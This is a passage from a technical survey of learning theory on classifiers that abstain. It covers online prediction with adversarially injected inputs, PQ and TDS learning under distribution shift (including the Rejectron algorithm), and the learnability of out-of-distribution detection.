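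When the hypothesis class is finite, allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of times it abstains. Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum studied this trade-off in 2010. A simple rule shows why allowing mistakes helps. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and two labels, and the learner may make one mistake.

- If fewer than 100 of the surviving hypotheses give the less popular label, the learner predicts the more popular one. If this turns out to be wrong, at most 99 hypotheses are left. The learner then stops guessing and abstains at most 98 more times.
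- If at least 100 hypotheses give the less popular label, the learner abstains. The true label eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 99 times.

In total, the learner abstains at most 197 times instead of 9,999. If it is allowed two mistakes, a similar rule reduces the number to about 60. A learner that always follows the majority never abstains, and it makes at most 13 mistakes because each mistake eliminates at least half of the hypotheses.

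### Ordinary inputs mixed with injected ones

Assuming that an adversary picks every input is often too pessimistic. For example, most of a hospital's patients resemble earlier ones, and only a few have symptoms no one there has seen before. Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Abhishek Shetty proposed a model for streams of inputs like this in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*.

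In this model, the ordinary or "clean" inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Before each round, an adversary chooses either to let the next clean input through or to inject an input of its own, and it may do so without limit. The learner isn't told which inputs are clean. It predicts or abstains, and then sees the label, which always comes from the same target function in the class. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

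For thresholds in this model, the unanimity learner makes no mistakes, and on average it abstains on at most about 2 ln *T* clean inputs in *T* rounds, or about 28 when *T* is one million. The argument for i.i.d. data still works because injected readings have correct labels and can only narrow the disputed gap.

The machine with the narrow band of dangerous speeds shows why allowing mistakes can help. A learner allowed one mistake can predict "safe" until it comes across a dangerous speed, rather than abstaining on every untested speed. From then on, it abstains only near the edges of the band. It makes one mistake, and in a million rounds it abstains on no more than about 55 clean inputs on average.

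For a real machine, even one wrong "safe" might be unacceptable. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which mistakes are tolerable. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work on that branch early. A wrong guess wastes some computation. If the processor abstains, it waits until the program reaches the branch, which reveals the right answer anyway.

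### Adding up the remaining uncertainty

For more complicated classes, the learner needs a general way to decide when a guess is worth the risk. Suppose first that it knows the distribution of clean inputs. Goel and colleagues measure the uncertainty in a version space *V* by ρ*ₖ*(*V*), the probability that the hypotheses in *V* can label *k* fresh clean inputs in every possible way. For *k* = 1, this is the probability that the surviving hypotheses disagree on a clean input. For *k* above the VC dimension *d*, it is zero.

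Their algorithm tracks one of these probabilities at a time, starting with ρ*_d* and moving down a level whenever the current one becomes tiny. It makes at most about *d*² ln *T* mistakes and abstains on at most 6*d* clean inputs on average. The mistake bound contains *d*² because the count of mistakes restarts at every level.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by combining all levels into one number, the weighted shattering potential:

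Θ(*V*) = 1 + βρ₁(*V*) + β²ρ₂(*V*) + … + β*ᵈ*ρ*_d*(*V*).

The learner chooses β, and a larger β means more mistakes and fewer abstentions. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner calculates what the potential would be if the new input's label were 0, and what it would be if the label were 1.
2. If both numbers are more than three quarters of the current potential, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label that gives the larger number.
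4. If the prediction is wrong, it discards every hypothesis that made the same prediction.

The machine is a good example because intervals have VC dimension 2. Suppose clean speeds are uniform between 0 and 1, β is a million, and the first speed is 0.1. No speeds have been tested yet, so the potential is about 10¹², almost all of it from the last term. If 0.1 is dangerous, an interval of dangerous speeds must contain it. Two fresh speeds can then take all four combinations of labels only if they lie on opposite sides of 0.1, which has probability 0.18. If 0.1 is safe, they must lie on the same side, which has probability 0.82. The potential would therefore fall to about 18 per cent of its current value if 0.1 is dangerous and 82 per cent if it is safe. The learner predicts "safe" because a mistake would remove most of its uncertainty.

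The bound on mistakes follows from steps 2 to 4. After a mistake, the potential drops to the smaller of the two numbers, which is at most three quarters of its previous value. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)*ᵈ* and never falls below 1, because the target function stays in the version space. The number of mistakes is therefore at most *d* ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

The number of abstentions can be bounded as follows. If the version space can label a group of *k* inputs in every way when the new input *x* has label 0, and also when it has label 1, then it can label the group and *x* together in every way. So the two numbers in step 1 add up to at most Θ(*V*) + *E*(*x*), where *E*(*x*) is the sum over *k* of β*ᵏ* times the probability that *V* can label *x* and *k* fresh clean inputs in every way. The learner abstains only if the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 Θ(*V*), which requires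 *E*(*x*) to exceed Θ(*V*)/2. If *x* is a clean input, the average of *E*(*x*) is ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + β^(*d*−1)ρ*_d*, which is at most Θ(*V*)/β, so *E*(*x*) exceeds Θ(*V*)/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over *T* rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most 2*T*/β clean inputs on average.

With β = *T*, this is at most two. For *d* = 2 and a million rounds, the bound on mistakes is 2 ln(1,000,001)/ln(4/3), or about 96. The bound holds in every run, even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does, and however many inputs it injects.

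When *d* is this small, the earlier algorithm has a smaller upper bound on mistakes, about 55, but it may abstain on 12 clean inputs instead of two. The new potential does better for larger classes. With *d* = 10, it reduces the bound on mistakes from about 1,400 to 480 and the bound on clean abstentions from 60 to two.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner rarely knows the clean distribution, and it can't estimate it from the stream because it doesn't know which inputs are clean. Goel and colleagues found algorithms that work without knowing this distribution for classes with VC dimension 1 and for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The number of mistakes and the number of abstentions on clean inputs grow roughly like √*T* rather than ln *T*.

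Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that no learner can avoid this, even when the VC dimension is 1. Their proof uses a tree, like nested folders on a computer. The folders go a thousand levels deep, and each contains a thousand subfolders. A lost file is in one of the deepest folders, and a folder has the label "yes" if the file is anywhere inside it.

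The stream consists of 1,000 stages of 1,000 rounds each. In the first stage, the inputs are random subfolders of the top folder, and only one of these is a "yes". In the second stage, the inputs are random subfolders of that "yes" folder, and each later stage moves down another level towards the file. The adversary picks one stage at random to be clean and injects the inputs in all the others.

Every stage looks the same to the learner, so each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on a clean input. A "no" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong until the right subfolder has appeared, and that subfolder has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing during its stage. The learner therefore has a similar chance of an error in each round whether it answers or abstains, which adds up to a few hundred errors over a million rounds. A learner that knew the clean distribution would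 make at most 48 mistakes and two clean abstentions on average.

In the same month, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every class with a finite VC dimension *d*. It assumes an oblivious adversary, which chooses all its injections in advance. The algorithm runs a huge number of learners in parallel, each treating a different selection of earlier rounds as clean, and at least one selection is right. Over *T* rounds, for any α from 0 to 1/3, it makes on the order of *T*^(3α) mistakes and, ignoring logarithms, *d*²*T*^(1−α) abstentions on clean rounds. With α = 1/4, both grow like *T*^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds.

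Yu and Blanchard also extended the lower bound. For any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner to make either *T*^α/32 mistakes or *T*^(1−α)/2 clean abstentions on average. This left a wide gap. Edelman and Goel narrowed it for linear classifiers in the plane, with an algorithm whose errors grow like *T*^(2/3).

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for oblivious adversaries in November 2026 with a version of their potential that counts groups of past examples and requires no probabilities. A group counts if the class can label it in every possible way while still matching the labels of all the other past examples. Each such group of *k* examples adds β*ᵏ* to the potential. The learner uses the same three-quarters rule as before, but with a small β.

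With the four temperature readings, solid at 10 and 25 degrees and liquid at 60 and 80, the only single readings that count are those at 25 and 60. If either label were removed, that reading could be solid or liquid. The label at 10 would still be certain, because the substance is solid at 25. The number of groups that count is a better measure than their share, which here is two in four, because an adversary could inject another 96 readings at 10 degrees. The share would then fall to two in 100, while the number would stay at two and the gap between 25 and 60 would be as wide as before.

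The vibrating machine example shows how the potential leads the learner to risk a prediction. After *n* safe tests at different speeds, all *n* results count, so the potential is roughly 1 + *n*β. If the next speed were dangerous, only that speed and its nearest neighbours on each side would still be in doubt, and the potential would fall to nearly 1. The learner therefore starts to predict "safe" once *n* is a little over 1/(3β), which is about 240 tests for β = 0.0014.

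The argument for the mistake bound changes because the potential can now grow. In the simplest version, it grows by a factor of at most 1 + β in each round, and every mistake still cuts it by at least a quarter. The fraction of rounds with mistakes is therefore at most roughly proportional to β.

The bound on abstentions comes from counting the examples in a given history that would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. There are at most about 2*d*/β of them, however many inputs the adversary has injected. The clean inputs arrive in random order, so the latest of *i* clean inputs is one of these examples with probability at most about 2*d*/(β*i*). Summing this over the whole stream gives *d*/β times a logarithm. Blanchard and colleagues remove the logarithm by giving more weight to older examples, which encourages the learner to resolve older uncertainties first.

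For any α from 0 up to (but not including) 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of *T*^α and its clean abstentions to the order of *dT*^(1−α). They prove, by combining *d* copies of the folder tree, that no learner can improve on this for every class by more than a constant factor. For *d* = 2 and a million rounds, the rates without their constants are as follows.

| α | Mistakes, *T*^α | Clean abstentions, *dT*^(1−α) |
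|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 63,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 63 |

If the learner sets β to √(*d*/*T*) to balance the two kinds of error, both are on the order of √(*dT*), or about 1,400. With the constants included, the explicit bound on mistakes is about 9,700, or nearly 1 per cent of all rounds. Almost the same rates hold when the learner doesn't see the label after abstaining, as happens when nobody follows up the cases it declines.

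### Adversaries that react

The proof of the abstention bound for unknown distributions shuffles the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed. This argument fails against an adaptive adversary, which chooses its injections in response to earlier rounds. If the clean inputs came in a different order, the adversary would inject different inputs, so the original and shuffled histories are no longer comparable.

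Yu and Blanchard avoid this problem for classes with a finite "reduction dimension", such as linear classifiers. This dimension limits how many different version spaces a small number of labelled examples can produce, where version spaces count as different if they label a given fixed set of inputs differently. Blanchard and colleagues improve the rates for such classes to match the oblivious case, apart from factors that are powers of the dimensions and of ln *T*. These factors are very large. For linear classifiers with *p* features, the mistake bound includes the term *p*⁵(ln *T*)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, this term alone is about 16 million, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams.

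Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, gets smaller factors for linear classifiers with a different method, which uses brackets. A bracket is a pair of rules around a hypothesis. One outputs "yes" only where the hypothesis does, and the other outputs "yes" everywhere the hypothesis does and possibly elsewhere. Where the two rules agree, the hypothesis agrees with them, so a predictor that answers only there is wrong only when the hypothesis is wrong.

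At regular intervals, the learner draws up a finite list of brackets that covers the whole class, where each bracket is a pair of rules that agree on every input so far. It follows a randomly chosen bracket in each round, and it chooses brackets that have led to mistakes less often. Injected inputs do little harm, because two rules that agree on the entire history also agree on its clean part, even if the learner can't tell which part that is. If the rules are simple enough and there have been many clean inputs, the two rules in a bracket will rarely disagree on the next clean input.

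For linear classifiers with *p* features, the learner makes on the order of *T*^α·*p* ln(2*pT*) mistakes, and its clean abstentions grow like *T*^(1−α) plus a term in *p* and ln *T*. With two features, α = 1/2 and a million rounds, these formulas give about 30,000 mistakes and 1,500 clean abstentions, ignoring constants. The method also works for neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It works with arbitrary labels too, but the guarantee then only limits how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best hypothesis in the class.

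Nobody yet knows whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown and the adversary is adaptive. Brackets don't settle the question, because some classes of VC dimension 2 need an enormous number of them. Blanchard and colleagues also note that calculating their potential typically takes time exponential in *d*, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

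The adaptive adversary causes little trouble when the learner knows the clean distribution, so one remedy would be to give the learner some inputs that are certain to be clean. Edelman and Goel ask how many such inputs the learner would need to do nearly as well as one that knows the distribution exactly. The obvious way to estimate the probabilities in Goel and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of samples that grows like *T* raised to a power proportional to *d*.

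## Test data that differ from the training data

The online learners in the previous section keep receiving true labels, but many classifiers receive none after training. A hospital may use the same lung-scan classifier for years on unlabelled scans while its patients and their diseases change. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier trained before 2019 had no scans of lungs with COVID-19 in its training data.

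If a classifier is wrong on one input in a million, an adversary who finds that input can fill the whole test set with it and raise the error rate to 100 per cent. Abstaining doesn't help if the learner decides during training where to abstain, because the adversary can look for a mistake among the inputs that the learner still answers. Only a learner that makes no mistakes is safe. The unanimity rule gives such a learner, but for intervals and most other classes it may abstain on almost every input.

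The learner can do better if it sees the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides where to abstain. A thousand near-identical inputs are suspicious as a group even if each looks ordinary. This approach requires that inputs arrive in batches or that late warnings are still useful. For example, a website could filter images immediately and check each day's images again overnight, and a hospital would still benefit from finding a cluster of odd scans after a month.

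### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

Goldwasser and colleagues call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, and their model is known as PQ learning. The same target function labels both distributions, and it belongs to the hypothesis class. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and outputs a classifier together with a set of inputs on which to abstain. For any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, two shares must add up to at most ε:

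- the share of inputs from Q that the learner answers wrongly
- the share of inputs from P on which it abstains.

Abstentions are limited on P, even though the learner will be tested on Q, because no limit on Q is possible in general. If the training photographs show only house cats and dogs and every test photograph shows a lynx, the learner should abstain every time. The limit on P prevents it from also abstaining on familiar inputs.

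A limit on P also implies one on Q if the two distributions are similar. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. One such set is the set on which the learner abstains, so

(abstentions on Q) ≤ (abstentions on P) + (total variation distance between P and Q).

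Suppose the training photographs are half house cats and half dogs, while the test photographs are 45 per cent house cats, 45 per cent dogs and 10 per cent wild cats. The distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q is 0.1, so a learner that abstains on 1 per cent of inputs from P abstains on at most 11 per cent of inputs from Q.

This bound can be very loose, and at a distance of 1 it is useless. Yet a learner that has narrowed a substance's melting point to between 25 and 60 degrees can safely answer for any temperature above 60, including temperatures far outside its training data. A second bound covers inputs that are only more common in the test data. If some kinds of scan are up to five times as common under Q as under P, the probability under Q of drawing one of those scans and abstaining on it is at most five times the overall abstention rate under P.

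### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for ways in which its own classifier could be badly wrong on the test set:

1. It finds a hypothesis *h* that fits all the training examples.
2. It looks for another hypothesis *c* that also fits them all, but disagrees with *h* on as many as possible of the test inputs it has not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, it rejects every input on which they disagree and returns to step 2.
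4. Otherwise it stops, and uses *h* on every input it has not rejected.

The vibrating machine example shows the difference from the unanimity rule. Engineers have tested 1,000 speeds and found them all safe. The learner must now judge 1,000 new speeds, of which 200 lie in the same gap between two neighbouring tested speeds and the other 800 each lie in a separate gap. The unanimity rule abstains on all 1,000 new speeds.

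Rejectron, with ε set to 5 per cent, starts with the hypothesis that every speed is safe. In the first round it finds a band that contains the 200 bunched speeds and no tested speed. It rejects this band because the band disagrees with "always safe" on 20 per cent of the test set. In the next round no remaining band contains more than one new speed, so Rejectron stops and answers "safe" for the other 800, with at most one error.

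The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The target function fits all the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the target function would disagree with *h* on those examples, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

Rejectron never rejects a training example, and this limits how often it abstains. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and at most 1/ε hypotheses determine the rejected region. For a class of VC dimension *d*, such a region has a complexity of about *d*/ε. If it contains none of *n* random examples from P, its probability under P is at most about *d*/(ε*n*), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε therefore lowers the limit on errors but raises the limit on abstentions, and the two limits are equal when ε is √(*d*/*n*).

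In step 2, Rejectron can use any procedure for empirical risk minimisation. It makes an artificial dataset with *n* + 1 copies of each training example, correctly labelled, and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled with the opposite of what *h* predicts. Misclassifying one training example adds *n* + 1 errors, which is more than misclassifying all *n* test inputs would add. The hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset therefore fits the training examples and disagrees with *h* on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.

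The guarantee also holds against an adversary who knows the target function, the classifier and the algorithm's code, and who can replace any number of the test inputs. Rejectron selects which inputs to reject after receiving the altered test set. With high probability, its errors stay below the limit, as does the share of the test set that is unaltered but rejected.

### The cost of an unknown shift

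When P and Q are the same, an ordinary learner's error falls like *d*/*n*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on √(*d*/*n*) for every class by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For *d* = 4 and *n* = 10,000 examples, *d*/*n* is 0.0004 and √(*d*/*n*) is 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a drug works on every strain of a bacterium except one of 100 rare strains. In the training laboratory, each rare strain makes up one sample in 10,000 and the rest are a common strain. The test laboratory receives only the rare strains, in equal proportions. After 10,000 labelled training samples, about 37 of the rare strains have not appeared. If the resistant strain is among them, a learner that answers "works" for all 37 is wrong on 1 per cent of Q. If it abstains on all 37, it abstains on 0.37 per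 cent of P. Both figures are on the order of 1/√*n*, which is 1 per cent here. Had the test samples come from P, the same mistake would have affected one sample in 10,000.

Unlabelled samples don't help in this case, since the learner could know Q exactly and still not know which strain is resistant.

Rejectron's guarantee is weak for 10,000 examples once its constants and logarithms are included. For *d* = 4 and 95 per cent confidence, it allows abstentions on up to 18 per cent of P and errors on up to 37 per cent of Q. Lowering the limit on abstentions to 1 per cent takes about five million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

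Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root with their fixed penalty for abstaining. A mistake has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a smaller penalty α, and only the total penalty on the test set matters. Their learner chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst total possible under any hypothesis that fits the training data. On the 1,000 machine speeds, with α = 0.1, answering everywhere could give a total of 200, and abstaining everywhere gives 100. The learner does best to abstain on 199 of the 200 bunched speeds, which adds 19.9, and risk one mistake.

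The expected cost per test input is at most α times the total variation distance, plus 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*. For *d* = 4 and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 0.012. This upper bound doesn't contradict the lower bound, because abstentions on P no longer count. In the bacteria example the distance is 0.99, so the upper bound allows the learner to abstain on nearly every test sample. The upper bound also applies only to the average cost. A bound that holds with high probability needs an extra term on the order of α/√*n*.

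### Letters and capitals

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, 7,000 of each, and made two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. To imitate a spammer, they filled the rest of the first set with 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing a single pixel very slightly in each copy. The rest of the second set consisted of capital letters.

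The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejects any image that looks too much like a test image. With a suitable cut-off, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on both test sets.

The researchers compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training when to abstain. SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, with an error rate of 0.81 per cent, because it rejected almost nothing else in that test set. Its error rate on the spammer's test set was 76.78 per cent. (This figure seems to refer to the spammer's half alone, since SelectiveNet misread only 0.02 per cent of ordinary letters.)

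The experiment confirms the argument about repeated mistakes, but it is an easy test of the remedy because thousands of copies of eight images are not hard to spot. A single round of rejection also has no guarantee. A classifier that separates training from test inputs can miss a suspicious cluster in the middle of the training data if its hypotheses are too simple to isolate it. Rejectron was designed to catch such clusters.

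Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning where it would abstain mainly on one group of people. Commercial programs that guess gender from photographs have been much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained few such faces. A PQ learner might abstain on those faces instead of misclassifying them, but the researchers think it would be better to collect more varied data or not use machine learning for the task.

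### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron needs a reasonable number of examples, but step 2 can take far too long. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on an arbitrary dataset is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general algorithm. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a model that allows faster algorithms. Their learner sees the same data as a PQ learner, but it either accepts the test set and returns a classifier for all of it, or rejects the test set as a whole. A learner in this model, called TDS learning, must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

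- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from Q.
- Completeness: if P and Q are the same, it accepts.

The test is easy for thresholds. Suppose many readings have narrowed the melting point to between 44.9 and 45.1 degrees. The learner counts how many test temperatures fall in that gap. If hardly any fall there, it accepts, since any threshold within the gap will classify the others correctly. If 30 per cent fall there, it rejects the whole set, whereas a PQ learner could still answer for the other 70 per cent. When P and Q are the same, few test temperatures fall in the gap, because few training temperatures did.

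Klivans and colleagues use this method, which they call the disagreement region method, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. It fails for other linear classifiers because the training data hardly constrain where the boundary lies if positive inputs are very rare. Reliable learning was so slow for the same reason.

In their second method, the learner calculates the average over the test inputs of each feature, each product of two features, and so on up to products of *k* features. It rejects if any of these averages differs much from its value under P. With ten features and *k* = 2, there are 65 averages. If all the averages match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels and predicts according to its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so when the averages match, two polynomials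 that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method also requires the target function to lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average.

Directly checking whether P and Q are equal would require a number of samples exponential in the number of features, even in simple cases. These tests need fewer samples because they check only for differences that could matter to the class.

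Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods for linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs. If both labels appear in the training examples, the learner can locate the boundary precisely and count the test inputs near it. If only one label appears, the learner uses the averages to confirm that the other label is also rare in the test data, and then always predicts the common one. With *d* features, this takes time *d*^(O(log 1/ε)), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent.

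TDS learning can still be much harder than ordinary PAC learning. For example, for convex sets with Gaussian training inputs, a PAC learner needs time exponential in roughly √*d*, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in *d*.

### Why the two models are equivalent

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner and rejects the test set if the PQ learner abstains on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. If P and Q are the same, that fraction will be about ε or less, so the test set passes. When a test set passes, the TDS learner answers every input, which adds at most 2ε to the error rate of ε that the PQ learner already allows.

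Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the opposite direction holds for any class with two labels, as long as the TDS learner works for every training distribution. This is surprising because a learner that rejects a whole test set gives no hint of which inputs caused the rejection.

Suppose the TDS learner looks at 1,000 unlabelled inputs at a time. It nearly always accepts 1,000 inputs from P, but often rejects 1,000 inputs from Q. Replacing all the inputs in a set from P, one by one, with inputs from Q therefore lowers the probability of acceptance, and at least one of the 1,000 replacements must account for a thousandth or more of the total fall. To test a single input, one puts it in that position, fills the other 999 places as they were at that replacement, and runs the TDS learner. If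 the learner accepts, the input is slightly more likely to have come from P.

Such a test is barely better than a coin toss, so the proof combines many of them in a branching program, a kind of flow chart that every input passes through. At each junction, the procedure runs the TDS learner again on only the training and test inputs that reach it. If the learner rejects them, the procedure extracts a new weak test, which sends inputs one way if they seem to come from P and the other way if they seem to come from Q. The finished flow chart divides the inputs into three kinds of region.

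| Region | What the PQ learner does there | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts the inputs in it | Uses the classifier that the TDS learner returns | Soundness limits the errors on test inputs in this region |
| Almost all its inputs come from Q | Abstains | Inputs from P hardly ever land here |
| Almost all its inputs come from P | Gives any answer | Inputs from Q hardly ever land here |

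In regions of the second kind, the probability under P is at most ε times the probability under Q, so the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. Regions of the first and third kinds each add at most ε to the error rate on Q.

Standard methods for combining weak tests, such as AdaBoost, give more weight to the inputs that earlier tests got wrong. That fails here because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted inputs. Its classifier would then be accurate only under the new weights, and there would be no further test to add. Dividing the inputs into regions avoids this, since each classifier has to be accurate only in its own region.

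Researchers already knew that PQ learning for arbitrary training distributions is as hard as reliable agnostic learning, the model with one-sided guarantees described earlier. The equivalence that Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 extends this hardness to TDS learning. For linear classifiers, reaching accuracy ε is at least as hard as PAC learning regions bounded by about 1/ε flat cuts. It is a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for even two cuts, and under standard cryptographic assumptions none exists when the number of cuts can grow polynomially. The obstacle is computing time, since Rejectron needs only about *d*/ε² examples.

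### Asking for labels first

The same paper avoids this problem for linear classifiers by letting the learner request the label of any input before it receives the test set. These requests, called membership queries, let the learner calculate the boundary's direction instead of having to search for a boundary that fits the data it has.

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin. The learner draws random points from a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin, requests their labels, reverses the sign of every point labelled negative, and takes the average. By symmetry, all directions cancel except the one at right angles to the boundary. With enough points, the average gives this direction to within a small angle, which determines the label of any input that is not too close to the boundary.

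The training inputs might all lie very close to the boundary, so the learner uses a Forster transform to stretch and squeeze the space until a fair number of them are further away. It settles those, sets them aside and repeats this on the rest. With ten features, it takes at most 212 rounds to reduce the unsettled share of the training inputs to half a per cent.

The learner applies the same sequence of transformations to test inputs and abstains on any input that no round settles. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct, whatever the test distribution. Reliable learning requires this, and Hopkins and colleagues' lower bound for reliable learning grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues note that the bound applies only when all questions concern points within a ball. Far outside the ball, about half of all directions lie on the positive side.

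In practice, people may be unable to label a point so far from all real data, such as the patient with 0.7 of a symptom.

### Well-behaved training data

The hardness results concern arbitrary training distributions. Much faster algorithms exist if the training inputs are, for example, Gaussian, and they still require no assumptions about the test inputs.

TDS learners that compare averages tend to reject harmless test sets. Suppose a feature has an average square of 1 in the training data. If one test input in 10,000 has the value 1,000 and the rest are unchanged, the average square in the test data is about 101. The learner then rejects the whole test set because of a change with a total variation distance of 0.0001.

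Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove such outliers instead. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It then rejects the inputs on which that polynomial is largest, with a cut-off chosen so that nearly all of them are outliers, and repeats until no such polynomial is left. This gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, including one that learns linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs in time *d*^(O(log 1/ε)). It also gave TDS learners that accept a test set whose distance from the training distribution is on the order of ε.

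The method was much less efficient for DNF formulas, which are rules such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache". For a formula with *s* such combinations and *d* features, earlier PQ learners took time *d* to a power of about √*s*. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduces the power to the order of (log *s*)² when the training inputs are drawn uniformly at random. This nearly matches the known running time for PAC learning without shift.

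They do it by first learning a classifier from the training data and then checking the inputs it labels "yes" separately from those it labels "no". Within each group, the training and test averages need not match exactly. If training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and test inputs between 0 and 1, a classifier that answers "yes" above 0 does so for half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs. A learner couldn't remove this difference without rejecting half of the training distribution. The algorithm therefore rejects inputs only where the test average exceeds the training average by more than a chosen factor. The improvement matters mainly in theory, because (log *s*)² is still about 190 for a million combinations, before constant factors.

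*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first TDS learners for neural networks with proven limits on running time. These learners predict numbers instead of yes-or-no labels. In the best case, the running time is polynomial in every relevant quantity. This requires that the network has one hidden layer of smooth "sigmoid" units, the training inputs are bounded, and polynomials of those inputs rarely take extreme values. The test labels must also be limited in size, because an adversary could otherwise use a few enormous values to make the average error arbitrarily large.

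For a broad family of more general networks, with ten units in one hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the running time includes 2 raised to a power of about 630, before constants. None of these results comes close to covering the networks in commercial use.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs without a sample of them

PQ and TDS learners can examine test inputs. Many practical systems instead try to detect out-of-distribution inputs one at a time, using only the training data. Detecting such inputs is different from recognising that a label is undetermined. In the melting example, a temperature of 500 degrees is far outside the training data but its label is certain, while the label at 40 degrees, in the middle of the data, is unknown.

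In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner can detect inputs from a distribution it was not trained on. The learner trains only on inputs from the known distribution. At test time, an unknown share of inputs comes from another distribution. The learner must flag those inputs and classify the rest. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's expected loss approaches that of the best hypothesis in its class, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

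No learner can always find the best detector of foreign inputs if the known and foreign distributions may overlap freely. Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the test inputs are foreign. If the foreign inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. If they all lie between 0 and 0.1, a detector does better by rejecting everything in that range, even though it also rejects a tenth of the known inputs. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can choose correctly in both.

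In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for a second measure of success, which requires only that known inputs score higher than foreign ones. They also show that ruling out overlap is often not enough to make detection learnable. For standard neural networks without overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but only because their pixels can be coloured in a finite, though astronomically large, number of ways. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

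They had left open whether detection might become possible without overlap if the learner could choose from all hypotheses, not just a class of finite VC dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it remains impossible, even if the learner may collect as many examples as it likes before it stops. Suppose the learner receives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. At some point it must stop and accept most of that range. But the numbers might have come from a fixed list of a trillion values, with foreign inputs filling the spaces between them. The learner would almost certainly have seen the same kind of data and stopped in the same way, and it would then accept nearly every foreign input.

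Garov and Chaudhuri then ask which further assumptions make detection possible. In the table, "eventually" means that some learner always stops with a good detector, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ separates known from foreign inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
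| The known or the foreign inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| The known inputs form a convex region (with two or more features) | No | No |
| The known inputs form a convex region and have a density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited size |

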